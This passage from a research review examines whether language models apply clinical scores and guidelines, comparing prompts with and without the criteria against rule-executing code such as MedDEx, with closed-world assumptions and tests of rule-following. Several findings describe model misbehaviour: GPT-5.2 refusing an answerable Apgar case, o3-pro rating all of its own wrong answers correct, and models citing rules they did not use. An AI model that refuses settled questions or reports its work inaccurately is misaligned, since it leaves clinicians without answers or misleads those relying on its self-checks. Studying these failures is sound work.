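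The Cochrane questions have a better mix of answers. Always answering "yes" would be right for 61% of them, and GPT-4o-mini did no better than that. GPT-5 did somewhat better, but it scored only 48.7% on 75 questions that people had written. Its accuracy also depended on how well known the research was, rising from 59.1% for the least-cited reviews to 79.1% for those with more than 100 citations. The age of the reviews didn't explain this difference.

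Giving the models the abstract of the right review raised accuracy to 91.6% for GPT-4o-mini and 93.2% for GPT-5. Abstracts from an ordinary search of PubMed, a database of medical research, raised it to 79.9% and 75.2%. However, Wang and Chen extrapolated the GPT-5 figures from 500 questions that it had first got wrong. GPT-5 had initially answered 67.8% of all questions correctly, and the search results corrected 23% of the 500 wrong answers, which gives 67.8 + 0.23 × 32.2 = 75.2%. This calculation assumes that the added text never spoiled a right answer, but supporters of asking directly worry that it can. For GPT-4o-mini, an abstract chosen at random lowered accuracy by about two points, which is within the margin of error.

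### The Kenyan vignettes

Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, gave five models 507 short cases written by Kenyan nurses. The prompt described the model as a professor of primary healthcare in Kenya and instructed it to "leverage local guidelines where appropriate". The prompt was question-based because it contained no guideline text.

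Experienced Kenyan family doctors rated the answers from 1 to 5 without being told who had written them. The models averaged between 4.25 and 4.72 for alignment with guidelines, and the clinicians who answered the same cases averaged 2.86.

The two groups were doing different jobs, which may explain part of that large gap. The clinicians answered as they would when advising a nurse they could assume was competent, and their median answer was 100 words long. The models' median answers ran from 377 to 1,015 words, leaving far more room for the steps a guideline recommends. The clinicians received their lowest rating for leaving out critical information. More than half of them had been working for less than a year. Mwaniki and colleagues write that they did not design the tasks to be directly equivalent, and that a lower score may reflect sensible decisions about scarce resources.

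The raters also agreed poorly with each other. Depending on what they were rating, weighted kappa ranged from 0.07 to 0.55 for the clinicians' answers and never exceeded 0.40 for the models'.

The study still shows that models can produce advice that local doctors consider close to the guidelines, even when the models aren't given the text. It had no condition in which the models received the guidelines, so it can't show whether the text would have helped. General agreement with guidelines is also a looser standard than correctly judging whether a particular patient meets a threshold.

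### When the model cannot list the criteria

A more direct way to check whether a model knows a set of criteria is to ask it to list them. In *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity Scores in Patients At-Risk*, Chen, Horga and Escola (2026) wanted o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, to rate interviews with people at high risk of schizophrenia on the Brief Psychiatric Rating Scale (BPRS). The extended BPRS rates 24 symptoms from 1 to 7. The model could not reliably list those symptoms, and it could not list the items of PSYCHS, a newer interview for people at risk of psychosis.

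The researchers therefore put the full BPRS instructions in the prompt. They had to add that a rating of 1 means the symptom is absent, because the instructions didn't include this.

With the manual, the model did about as well as a human rater on interviews that followed the PSYCHS format. For the typical symptom, its rating was within one point of the clinician's rating 84% of the time, and human raters in an older study agreed that closely 83% of the time. Chen and colleagues call the manual critical, but they report no scores without it, so the size of the benefit is unknown. They also didn't try a prompt with the 24 names and no definitions, which could have shown whether the model lacked only the list or also didn't know what the items meant.

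They contrast this with the PHQ-8, an eight-item depression questionnaire. Studies of depression typically don't supply the PHQ-8's definitions, probably because it is much more common in the models' training data than the BPRS. Researchers use the BPRS widely, so a scale's standing in its own field is a poor guide to whether a model has learned it. A newer or larger model might well be able to list the BPRS's 24 items, and anyone who plans to use one can check in a minute by asking it.

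### Reciting a score and applying it

Watanabe and colleagues also asked for the criteria first, naming 16 clinical scores and having eight models describe the items and points of each. A doctor judged 88% of the descriptions correct on average, from 69% for Llama 4 Maverick to 100% for o3-pro. Each model then received cases only for the scores it had described correctly, again without the criteria in the prompt. Its errors on those cases are therefore unlikely to come from not knowing the criteria.

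When a case included every item, the models were right at least 93% of the time with the plain prompt, and four of the eight made no mistakes. These results are better evidence for asking directly than the heart questions or the Kenyan ratings. If the score is well known and the record is complete, a strong model may not need the criteria.

The models did much worse when the case left items out. Missing information doesn't always matter. Let S_min be the total if every missing item adds the fewest possible points, S_max the total if every missing item adds the most, and T the threshold:

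- If S_min ≥ T, the patient meets the criterion whatever the missing items are.
- If S_max < T, the patient cannot meet it.
- If S_min < T ≤ S_max, the record doesn't settle the answer.

For the man with the broken ankle, S_min is 4, S_max is 6 and T is 5, so his case is open unless the prompt says how to treat unmentioned symptoms.

With the plain prompt, the models were right on 80% to 100% of the incomplete cases that had a definite answer, but on only 11% to 64% of the open ones. Gemini 3 Pro's answer about a man with pancreatitis shows how a model can get an open case wrong. It correctly listed the eight criteria of the Glasgow-Imrie score, which rates the severity of the disease, and the threshold of three points. The case gave four of the values, none of which scored a point, and omitted the other four, so the total could have been anything from 0 to 4. The model's answer noted that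 at least three of the missing values would have to be abnormal to reach the threshold, but still concluded "Not met".

GPT-5.2 made the opposite mistake with an Apgar score, which rates a baby's condition just after birth. The known items already added up to 7, enough to count as normal, but the model declined to answer because the case didn't mention muscle tone.

Mistakes like Gemini's were far more common. When the models reasoned first, 102 of their 125 errors came from assuming a plausible value for something the case didn't give. A doctor might make the same guess about the man with pancreatitis and be right, but the score would no longer support the answer. Adding the official criteria to the prompt might not have helped, because the models had already recited them correctly. Asking the models to work out the lowest and highest possible totals seems more promising, although Watanabe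 and colleagues did not test this.

Psychiatric diagnosis shows a similar gap between knowing criteria and applying them. *MentalBench* (2026) contains 24,750 invented cases based on the DSM-5 criteria for 23 disorders. GPT-5.1 chose the right diagnosis for 94% of the cases that read like a clear medical chart. It scored 70% on cases where two disorders share symptoms but the text includes the detail that distinguishes them. When that detail was missing and both diagnoses remained possible, it gave the correct pair only 22% of the time, and most of its errors came from giving a single diagnosis.

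Many open models had the reverse problem. Gemma 3 27B scored 93% on the clear charts but 9% on the cases with a deciding detail, because these models tended to keep diagnoses that the detail should have excluded. When the prompt asked for exactly one diagnosis, all the models tested did well on these cases. They could evidently choose the better diagnosis, but not judge when to give only one. The instruction to give one diagnosis contained no psychiatric information, though nobody in a real clinic would know in advance that only one was correct.

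A model that has learned every item of a scale can also set the threshold for a positive screen too high or too low. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (Lin, 2026) applied the PHQ-8 to 189 interviews, using 880 combinations of model, wording and scoring method. Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B were almost equally good at ranking people by severity. But in a group of 100 people, 30 of whom screen positive on the questionnaire, Qwen would flag 24 people and miss 14 of the 30, while Mistral would flag 80 and miss one.

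Adding one line to the prompt, an instruction to rate only symptoms that the person explicitly reported, lowered the share of people flagged by a median of 27 percentage points. The instruction is a policy for reading interviews, and a model could recite the PHQ-8 perfectly without this showing which policy it would follow. The study used fairly small open models, but the larger ones were no better at setting the threshold for flagging someone, even though they ranked people better.

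### Recognising a guideline and following it

Tan and colleagues tried to measure both knowledge and use on a much larger scale. For each of their 32,155 recommendations, a model wrote a conversation in which a clinician applies it to a patient. Eight models then performed two tasks. In the detection task, they read the whole conversation, picked out any clinical recommendations and named the guidelines they came from. In the adherence task, they saw the conversation only up to the point where the clinician gives the recommendation, and wrote the next reply. GPT-4o judged the results.

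| Model | Found the recommendation | Named the guideline | Gave the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5% | 29.7% | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6% | 13.2% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 7.9% | 41.8% |
| Llama3-8B | 79.4% | 5.3% | 21.8% |

Tan and colleagues interpret the difference between the first and last columns as a gap between knowing guidelines and applying them. But in the detection task, the text the model reads already contains the recommendation. Finding it requires careful reading and some sense of what a recommendation looks like, and a model could do it without having seen the guideline before. This may be why Llama3-8B, a small model from 2024, did as well as GPT-5.

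The adherence task is closer to a question-based prompt, because the model has to produce the recommendation itself. The score of 63.2% is well below what the heart questions would suggest. This score is probably a little harsh, since a reply can be sensible without containing the specific recommendation the judge checked for. The judge could only answer yes or no, but people who checked a sample of its decisions considered about 44% of the replies partly right. The reported kappa of 0.70 between the judge and the people excludes all of these partly right replies.

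GPT-4o sometimes gave recommendations found in guidelines published after its release, and Tan and colleagues examined 20 such cases. Some new editions repeated old advice, such as yearly flu vaccination for everyone aged six months or older. In another case, the guideline recommended the drug tebentafusp for an eye cancer. GPT-4o said only that newer treatments such as immunotherapy might be an option, and the judge accepted this because tebentafusp is an immunotherapy. A model's answer can therefore seem up to date even if it leaves out the new recommendation.

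### A recitation check

These results suggest a simple test to run before writing a long prompt. In a new session, with no patient, the user can ask the model to state the criteria: every item, its definition and exclusions, the thresholds, and the decision rule. The user should repeat this several times, because a list that changes between attempts is unreliable. The user can then compare the answers with the current official document and any local rules, and add to the prompt whatever the model got wrong or left out.

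| What the comparison shows | What to put in the prompt |
|---|---|
| The model can't list the items, as with the BPRS | The full criteria |
| The items are right but an exclusion or threshold is wrong | The corrected passage |
| The model gives the advice of an older edition | The new recommendation, with its date |
| The local rule differs, as with the Dutch hospital's rule that vomiting isn't nausea | The local rule |
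| Nothing covers missing information | An instruction for unmentioned items |

A person has to make the comparison. GPT-5 named the right guideline less than a third of the time in the detection task, so a reference from the model can't replace the document. Asking the model to check its own work isn't reliable either. When Watanabe and colleagues gave o3-pro its own answers to the 32 open cases, it rated all 32 correct, but only 11 were.

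Nobody appears to have tested this check as a whole, and it can overstate or understate how well a model will apply the criteria. A model that recites them perfectly may still fill in missing values, keep a diagnosis it should exclude, set the diagnostic threshold too low, or ignore the criteria when responding to a patient's story. A model that makes mistakes when listing the criteria might still recognise each symptom when it reads about it.

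These problems can be found only by testing the model on cases with known answers, ideally with and without the added text. A few dozen cases may be enough. Lin used 40 labelled interviews to reset each model's cut-off, which raised average accuracy from 61% to 75%. Even then, two models chosen at random disagreed about one person in five.

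## The case for running the rule as code

Putting the whole rule in the prompt usually helps, but the model may still not follow it. *MedGUIDE* supports both claims. Its 7,747 multiple-choice questions come from 55 decision trees of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of American cancer centres. For each question, a language model wrote a patient story to fit one path through a tree, and the answer options are all of that tree's end points. Seventeen models answered the questions with and without the relevant tree in the prompt.

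| Model | Accuracy without the tree | Accuracy with the tree |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 64.4% | 77.5% |
| o4-mini | 60.8% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.6% | 60.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 56.5% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 55.5% | 74.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.5% | 72.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 51.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.6% | 67.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.4% | 66.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 49.4% | 67.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.9% | 62.5% |
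| ClinicalCamel-70B | 46.8% | 61.0% |
| Medalpaca-7B | 41.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 31.2% | 35.4% |
| Medalpaca-13B | 27.2% | 29.1% |
| Meditron-70B | 25.3% | 49.0% |
| Meditron-7B | 17.0% | 29.2% |

All but one of the models improved with the tree in the prompt, typically by about 15 percentage points. The small Llama-3.1-8B with the tree did better than GPT-4.1 without it, which had the best score of all 25 models that answered without a tree. Training models further on the trees, instead of including them in the prompt, mostly produced small gains.

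One question concerned a 16-year-old with Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, whose lung metastases had disappeared after treatment. Without the tree, GPT-4.1 chose more chemotherapy with palliative surgery and gave a plausible explanation that did not account for the complete response in the lungs. With the tree, it followed the branch for a complete response and correctly chose to consider irradiating the whole lung.

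Even so, o4-mini, the best model with the tree, still got 22% of the questions wrong. Unless the questions were faulty, it must have misread the patient's details or taken a wrong branch. Newer models have similar trouble. *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models* reports results on MEGA-CDP, a test that gives models a complete guideline and a case that the guideline can settle. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the right conclusion 75.4% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 65.1% and GPT-5.4 63.1%. Part of the shortfall may come from the test, because the far smaller Qwen3-8B scored 60.9%, almost as much as GPT-5.4.

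The third view is a response to these errors. Applying a guideline means finding the facts in the record and then working through the rule, and only the first step needs a language model. A few lines of code can check whether a patient has at least five of nine symptoms, and will do so the same way every time.

Programs that apply guidelines are much older than language models. Arden Syntax was a pioneering language for writing medical rules, and *Evaluation of PROforma as a language for implementing medical guidelines* (Sutton, Taylor and Earle, 2006) describes a system in another such language that recommended changes to patients' blood pressure drugs. These programs need patient data in a form they can read, and *Retrospective checking of compliance with practice guidelines for acute stroke care* describes the lack of a standard format as a famous problem of Arden Syntax. A language model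 can help by turning a doctor's free text into the facts that the program needs.

### How MedDEx divides the work

Lu and colleagues built a system of this kind called MedDEx. They tested it partly on 1,000 real lung cancer records, each with the plan that the treating doctor wrote. One record describes a patient whose surgeon had removed a 1.8 cm lung tumour. One of two nearby lymph nodes contained cancer, and the tumour had a mutation in the EGFR gene that certain drugs can target. MedDEx handled the case in four steps:

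1. **Extract typed facts.** The model reads the record and fills in a form. "Typed" means that each field accepts only certain kinds of value, such as yes or no, so the model can't answer with a vague paragraph. Here it recorded the surgery, the mutation, the tumour's size and the affected node.
2. **Compute derived values.** A calculator works out the cancer's stage from the extracted evidence. The stage has three parts: T for the tumour's size and local invasion, N for the lymph nodes, and M for distant spread. The result was T1bN1M0, the same as the doctor's.
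3. **Follow the decision graph.** The rule executor checks the entry conditions of nine treatment scenarios in a fixed order and stops at the first match. This patient had no distant spread and had already had curative surgery, so the executor chose treatment after surgery.
4. **Write the plan.** The model receives the record, the facts and the guideline text for the chosen scenario. It recommended the drug osimertinib for at least three years, as the doctor had.

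Only the first and last steps use the model. The rule executor R takes the completed set of facts s and returns the decision O = R(s), so the same facts always produce the same decision. A wrong decision must therefore come from a wrong fact or a wrong rule, and a person can check both. Another system, LCAgent, recorded no affected lymph nodes for the same patient. Anyone who reads its intermediate output can see where it went wrong, which is much harder when a model goes from record to plan in a single step.

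### The same facts and the same rules

The most informative experiment compares ways to carry out the third step. Lu and colleagues gave a model and the rule executor the same patient facts, including the correct stage, and had each choose one of the nine scenarios. They then gradually added help to the model's prompt. The table shows how often the choice exactly matched the scenario in the treating doctor's plan.

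| How the scenario was chosen | All patients | No distant spread | Metastatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a bare list of scenarios | 38.3% | 69.4% | 4.9% |
| + the guideline's entry rules, word for word | 59.5% | 69.2% | 49.1% |
| + chain-of-thought | 58.3% | 64.2% | 52.1% |
| + nine worked examples | 35.4% | 58.2% | 11.0% |
| + majority vote over five answers | 36.1% | 58.2% | 12.5% |
| + restricted output format, no chain-of-thought | 12.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
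| Rule executor | 79.9% | 73.5% | 86.8% |

The entry rules helped a lot, but only for patients with metastatic cancer, meaning cancer that had spread to distant parts of the body. For all other patients, agreement stayed at about 69%, and even code did only slightly better.

The content of the rules may explain this. For metastatic patients, the first check is whether the tumour has a mutation that drugs can target, the next is whether it has progressed after earlier treatment, and only later is there a check for whether the cancer has spread to just a few places. A patient can fit more than one description, so the order of the checks matters, and a list of scenario names doesn't give that order. The model's 4.9% is lower than the 11% expected from picking one of the nine scenarios at random, which suggests a consistent misunderstanding.

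Once the model had the entry rules, more reasoning made little difference to exact agreement. It did raise the share of cases in which the model chose the right broad group of scenarios, from 75.2% to 94.2%, the same as for code. The remaining gap was therefore in telling closely related scenarios apart. The worked examples sharply lowered exact agreement, even though they contained the rule executor's own decisions. Small models also did worse with raw examples in the depression study by Bao and colleagues, so this weakness may be common among them.

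The executor and the best prompt had the same facts and rules, so the gap of about 20 points between them reflects how well each applied the rules. The executor's remaining disagreements with the doctors aren't necessarily mistakes, since a doctor can have good reasons to depart from a guideline. Lu and colleagues also used a keyword program to match each doctor's plan to a scenario, and it could misread some plans.

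### How much code adds once the model has the guideline

Lu and colleagues also ran MedDEx on *MedGUIDE* and MEGA-CDP. The table compares its results with those of the same small models working alone. The MEGA-CDP figures are graded scores for agreement with the reference conclusion, so they aren't comparable with the accuracies given earlier.

| Test and model | Model alone | MedDEx |
|---|---|---|
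| *MedGUIDE*, Qwen3-8B | 68.8% | 69.7% |
| *MedGUIDE*, Llama-3.1-8B | 66.7% | 69.3% |
| MEGA-CDP, Qwen3-8B | 83.2% | 96.3% |
| MEGA-CDP, Llama-3.1-8B | 74.3% | 92.2% |

Every method in these comparisons, including any described as "alone", received the same guideline knowledge, so the table can't show what the guideline contributed.

The original *MedGUIDE* experiment fills that gap. Qwen3-8B scored 49.4% without the tree and 66.7% with it, and Lu and colleagues obtained 68.8% with the tree and 69.7% with code. The runs differed in detail, but nearly all of the improvement evidently came from supplying the tree. Code added so little partly because the rules could leave several answer options, and the model then had to choose among them.

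The gains on MEGA-CDP are much larger, but the executor's rules came from the same decision trees as the reference answers, which favours a program that follows them exactly.

MedDEx also takes less computation than systems in which several copies of a model discuss each case. On *MedGUIDE*, it needed two model calls and 1.1 seconds per question, while MedAgents, one such system, needed about 21 calls and 152 seconds and was slightly less accurate.

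All the models in these experiments had 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), far fewer than the leading models have. A stronger model would probably make fewer mistakes with the entry rules. With the O-RADS guideline in the prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol graded 95.9% of ovarian masses correctly, so code could have improved its accuracy by at most about four percentage points.

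### Too many guidelines in the prompt

In Lu and colleagues' tests of individual components, irrelevant guideline text harmed the treatment plans most. Normally the model writes its plan from the guideline for the chosen scenario. When it received the guidelines for all nine scenarios instead, agreement with the doctor's plan fell from 65.5 to 49.8 on a 100-point scale, and the precision of its drug recommendations fell from 73.9% to 60.3%.

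The extra text may have distracted the model, or the model may have had trouble working out which guideline applied while also writing a plan. In another variant, the model chose the scenario in a separate step and then received only the guideline for that scenario, and agreement fell by just 4.7 points. Most of the harm therefore seems to come from handling all nine guidelines at once rather than from letting the model choose.

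This matters even to people who don't plan to write code. A clinic that pastes all its guidelines into every prompt may get worse answers than one that first picks the right document. Picking it can be fairly easy. For *MedGUIDE*, a small model trained to pick the correct tree did so 98% of the time.

Including too little text can be just as harmful. Lu and colleagues also tested retrieval, which gave the model passages related to the patient. On *MedGUIDE*, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 68.8% to 51.7%, barely above its score with no tree. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 66.7% to 54.8%. A passage can closely match the patient's story and still leave out the branch that decides the case. When a guideline is a tree, retrieving the whole tree or none of it seems safer.

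### Code needs the right facts

Running the rule as code doesn't help much if the facts it is given are wrong. Lu and colleagues tested this by keeping the rule executor the same and gradually degrading its input. The figures in this test are lower than the 79.9% in the earlier one because the system had to work out the stage itself.

| Input to the rule executor | Exact agreement with the doctor's scenario |
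|---|---|
| Full input | 67.0% |
| Without the stage calculator | 65.3% |
| Also without a separate step for staging | 54.5% |
| Free text and a stage predicted by the model | 24.7% |

When the executor worked from free text and a predicted stage, it did worse than a model that was given correct facts and chose from a bare list. LCAgent, which also uses rules to choose the scenario but works from a written patient profile, has a similar weakness. With Qwen2.5-7B and English records, its treatment plans scored 45.1 for agreement with the doctors' plans, compared with 52.9 for a model that was simply given the task.

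In another experiment, Lu and colleagues varied the form of the facts and the method of staging separately. When the model wrote the facts as free text and worked out the stage itself, the final plans scored 46.2 for agreement. Calculating the stage in code raised this to 48.9, switching to typed facts raised it to 55.9, and doing both raised it to 57.6. Most of the gain came from requiring definite facts from the model, which a clinician could do in a prompt without writing a program.

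Even the full system often misread the records, getting the complete stage right in only 18% to 32% of cases, depending on the model and language. A calculation that needs several facts can fail often even when each fact is usually correct. With Qwen2.5-7B and English records, the system was right about T in 52% of cases, N in 71% and M in 67%. If those errors were independent, all three would be right in 0.52 × 0.71 × 0.67 ≈ 25% of cases, close to the actual 27%.

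Someone also has to write the rules. For MedDEx, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 drafted the code and the researchers checked it against the guidelines, though they note that this isn't independent clinical validation. Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026) studied this step more closely in *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, using Claude Opus 4.5 to turn British guidelines on pancreatic and lung cancer into executable rules. The model listed the medical terms, defined how they relate to each other, and then wrote the rules.

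Three clinicians compared the translations with the original text. The most common fault was a missing detail, such as the word "urgent". The model also made mistakes with the order of events, as in the advice to offer a scan before draining the bile duct. For lung cancer, only about 55% of the translations were correct. Because code applies a rule the same way every time, a missing "urgent" would affect every patient the rule covers.

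Gupta and colleagues then ran the pancreatic cancer rules on 20 patient descriptions written by oncologists. On average, 89% of the system's recommendations were correct, and it made 77% of the recommendations it should have. Most of the errors came from missing or extra patient facts rather than from the rules. This agrees with the results for MedDEx, although the 20 patients triggered only about 64% of the rules.

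### Asking the model one question at a time

Many guideline conditions need some judgement, such as whether a headache was "sudden", so a program can't look them up. In *CPGPrompt*, Deng, Martin and colleagues (2026) used a model at every branch. A model first turned the guideline into a tree, which the researchers checked by hand. A program then took GPT-4o through the tree with questions such as "Does the patient have a thunderclap headache?" A yes triggered an action, such as sending the patient to an emergency department, and a no led to the next question. Where a rule required two of three migraine symptoms, GPT-4o judged each one and the program counted them.

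The system was tested on invented patients with headache, lower back pain or possible prostate cancer. It never missed a patient who needed a referral, but most of the patients needed one. All 99 back pain patients did, as did 91 of the 96 prostate patients, so a program that always referred would have done about as well on those two groups. Among the headache patients, 98 needed a referral and 30 didn't. The reported precision of 0.82 implies that the system also referred 21 or 22 of those 30. Its F1 score on the headache patients was 0.90, compared with 0.87 for referring everyone.

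Choosing the exact action was harder, with an F1 of 0.44 for headache, 0.72 for back pain and 0.77 for prostate cancer. Deng and colleagues trace many headache errors to negation. When a note said something like "denies neurological deficits", the system tended to refer the patient anyway. The prostate guideline relies more on blood test thresholds, which are easier to judge. Deng and colleagues didn't test GPT-4o with a direct question or the whole guideline, so their results can't show whether the tree helped.

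The tree's structure makes false positives more likely, because the most urgent questions come first and a single wrong yes ends the process. If a healthy patient must pass 20 questions and the model wrongly answers yes to each one 5% of the time, the chance of at least one wrong yes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. This calculation assumes independent errors, but it shows why a long checklist needs very accurate answers.

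### A fixed triage checklist

Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, used a similar approach with a newer model, GPT-5.2, and got much better results. Their system decides how urgently a person who phones a nurse needs care. It reads the nurse's note and narrows 314 commercial guidelines to 50 candidates, from which the model picks one. The model then answers every question on that guideline's checklist with true or false, and code finds the most urgent question with a true answer. That question determines the advice, which ranges from calling an ambulance to staying at home. Some questions send the system to a different guideline, where it starts again.

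Code also handles combined conditions and exceptions. One question covers vomit that contains blood, except for a few red streaks that appeared only once. The model judges what the note describes, and the program combines its answers.

The test had 566 invented cases, and GPT-5.2 was used throughout.

| Method | Correct advice | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 47% | 44% | 10% |
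| Model with web search | 50% | 39% | 11% |
| Chosen guideline pasted into the prompt | 90% | 4% | 5% |
| Checklist with code | 95% | 2% | 4% |

This comparison includes a model without the guideline, the condition missing from the main MedDEx tables. Pasting in the guideline raised accuracy by 43 points. The checklist with code added five more, which cut the remaining errors roughly in half. Those five points can't all be credited to code, because the checklist also made the model answer each question explicitly and allowed it to switch guidelines.

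The cases also suited the system unusually well, because the guidelines' publisher wrote each one to test a particular checklist question. On two outside collections of cases, accuracy was only 41% and 58%. Clinical experts judged that those outside cases lacked the detail needed to decide them under the guidelines without asking the patient another question.

### When unmentioned counts as false

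The system can't ask that further question. It treats anything the note doesn't mention as false, which programmers call a closed-world assumption. One of the British rules that Gupta and colleagues converted shows the danger. It advises doctors to consider an urgent CT scan for people aged 60 or over who have lost weight and have at least one of seven other problems: diarrhoea, back pain, abdominal pain, nausea, vomiting, constipation or new diabetes. Suppose a nurse writes this note (the case is invented):

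> Woman, 66. Has lost 8 kg since the summer without trying. Very tired. Clothes no longer fit.

She meets the conditions for age and weight loss, and the note mentions none of the seven other problems. Under the closed-world assumption, all seven are treated as absent, so the rule doesn't recommend a scan. But she may have had back pain for a month that nobody asked about. If the note recorded it, the rule would recommend considering an urgent scan for possible pancreatic cancer.

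The model read the note correctly and the code applied the rule correctly. The error came from treating "nobody asked" as "no". The program would have received the same facts if the nurse had asked about all seven problems and the woman had denied them, so it can't distinguish a "no" from a missing answer.

A fact missing from the record can also trigger a recommendation. Another rule applies to people with an abnormal pancreas who do *not* have jaundice, and under the closed-world assumption a record that never mentions jaundice counts as no jaundice. This would be more dangerous in a rule that allows a drug unless the patient has a bleeding disorder.

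A safer program would record each fact as present, absent or unknown. For the CT rule, it could then compare the results with all the unknown facts absent and with all of them present, as with the lowest and highest possible totals of a clinical score. This woman doesn't qualify for a scan if all seven problems are absent but does if any is present, so the program should ask about them or pass the case to a clinician. Rules with exclusions need more care, because marking another fact as present can change the answer in either direction.

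The closed-world assumption has a practical purpose. Half of the triage notes in Janiszewski and colleagues' test had 81 words or fewer, and no nurse can write down every symptom a caller doesn't have. If the program treated every unmentioned emergency as possible, it could rarely advise anyone to stay at home. It would need a way to choose which missing facts to ask about, and that takes some of the clinical judgement the code was meant to avoid.

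Janiszewski and colleagues are developing a version that allows an "unknown" value and can ask the caller a question or refer the case to a nurse. MedDEx already allows "unknown" for a few facts, including whether the tumour has a treatable mutation, so that the model doesn't write the plan as if those facts were known. But its rules for choosing a scenario check only whether a mutation is present. A newly diagnosed patient with widespread metastatic cancer and no test result would therefore get the same scenario as one who had tested negative, and could miss out on a drug that targets the mutation.

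## Does the model apply the criteria it is given?

A rule-based program can only follow the rules in its code, but a model given the same rules in its prompt may still answer from associations it learned in training and cite the rules afterwards. The rules and the associations usually lead to the same answer, so a correct answer doesn't show which the model used.

In *GUIDEBENCH*, a non-medical test, Diao, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,272 tasks with written rules, such as rules for deciding whether two shop listings describe the same product. GPT-4o scored 86.5% with the rules and 80.9% without them, so it could evidently have reached most of its correct answers without reading them. The rules helped more with summaries, where they specify what to include, raising accuracy from 69.0% to 82.8%.

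The test also includes rules that a model rewrote so that the same input should lead to a different answer. A test of grounding needs such rules, but the main results give only one accuracy figure for each type of task and don't show how often an answer changed when its rule did.

The man with the broken ankle can illustrate three more direct tests. He has four of the nine symptoms and the rule requires five, so the correct answer is no.

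| Test | What the researcher does | What a grounded model does |
|---|---|---|
| Change the rule | Replaces "at least five symptoms" with "at least four" | Changes its answer to yes |
| Change the record | Replaces "I'm eating normally" with "I've hardly wanted to eat for three weeks" | Changes its answer to yes |
| Ask for quotations | Requires the patient's exact words for every symptom marked present | Quotes him on four symptoms and marks guilt absent |

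### Changing the rule

Lowering the threshold to four is a useful test because the real DSM-5 threshold is five, which probably appears many times in a model's training data. If the model still answers no, it may be using the threshold from its training data instead of the one in the prompt.

Answers vary at random, so the researcher should run each version several times. A version with "at least six" is also worth including. The answer should stay no, and a model that changes it may be reacting to any unfamiliar number. The prompt should explain that the new threshold is deliberate, perhaps because a study uses its own definition. Otherwise the model might treat "four" as a typo, which a clinician might want it to do.

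A wrong answer doesn't prove that the model relied on memory, either. Models also misapply unaltered rules, as Lu and colleagues found with the entry rules for lung cancer.

Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, made a more drastic change, using political texts rather than medical ones. Researchers sort such texts with a codebook that names and defines each category. Mishra and colleagues swapped the definitions between names. If "march" is now defined as a rally, for example, a model that follows the codebook should label a report of a rally "march". They tested Mistral-7B with ten swaps on 1,000 texts from each of three collections.

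| Collection | Categories | Followed the swapped definition | Kept the original label | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US protests | 8 | 11% | 56% | 33% |
| Political violence in Pakistan | 12 | 13% | 21% | 66% |
| Party manifestos | 49 | 3% | 30% | 67% |

Random guessing would match the swapped definitions 12.5%, 8.3% and 2.0% of the time, so the model did little or no better than chance. The definitions did affect its answers, however. With the correct codebook, its F1 on the Pakistani reports was about 0.55. If the definitions had no effect, its answers should have stayed much the same after the swap, but only 21% matched the original labels. Although F1 and simple agreement are different measures, the gap is large enough to suggest that the swap disrupted the model's answers without making them follow the swapped definitions.

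Mistral-7B is a small, older model, and redefining a word is a harsher test than changing a threshold. The ordinary meaning of "march" conflicts with the new definition, whereas changing "five" to "four" redefines no words. As Mishra and colleagues note, their test doesn't cover new boundaries for a category. A model could fail it and still apply a new threshold correctly.

Training Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B further on texts that people had labelled under the original codebook improved ordinary accuracy, but it also made both models 5 to 29 percentage points more likely to keep the original labels after the definitions were swapped. The share of answers that followed the swapped definitions rose reliably in only one of the six combinations of model and collection, by two percentage points. A model can therefore become more accurate without following the written criteria any more closely.

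Worked examples in the prompt also strongly influenced the model. When the researchers relabelled the examples to match the swapped definitions, the model followed those definitions much more often. A clinic that updates a definition in its prompt should therefore also update the examples, because old examples may lead the model to keep applying the old definition.

#### Changing the order of the rules

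A simpler check is to change the order of the rules but not their wording. He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, using four small models that classified what one political actor did to another. This task was also non-medical, but it depends on the kind of detail that matters in a guideline. For example, announcing a hunger strike counts as a threat, holding one counts as a protest, and ending one counts as yielding.

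Giving the models a detailed codebook instead of category names alone raised their average F1 across the categories from 0.457 to 0.633. But reversing the order of the codebook's entries, without changing the definitions, changed 21.2% of the answers on a set of 312 examples. He and colleagues also swapped names and definitions and got low scores, but their prompts still contained some of the original names, which makes that result harder to interpret.

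The reordering check needs no reference standard, so anyone can try it. *Codebook LLMs* (2024) proposes several such checks, including this one, also for political science. Another is to show the model a definition copied word for word from the codebook and ask which category it belongs to. A model that fails this is unlikely to apply the definition to a patient.

Reordering the rules doesn't always lower the score. In the coupon calculations that Diao and colleagues used, shuffling them left the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, unchanged at 65.4%. Equal numbers of answers could still have switched from right to wrong and from wrong to right, so the share of changed answers is more informative than the total score.

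#### When the prompt contradicts what the model knows

*Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) tested reasoning about everyday cause and effect, again outside medicine. When the prompt added new information, such as that heavy rain makes a boy eat vegetables, the models were right 60–75% of the time. When the prompt contradicted what they had learned in training, accuracy fell to nearly 50%, the baseline for the task, and further training helped only slightly. Models could have the same difficulty applying a clinic's local rule that contradicts a well-known national one. A rule about something absent from their training might be easier to follow.

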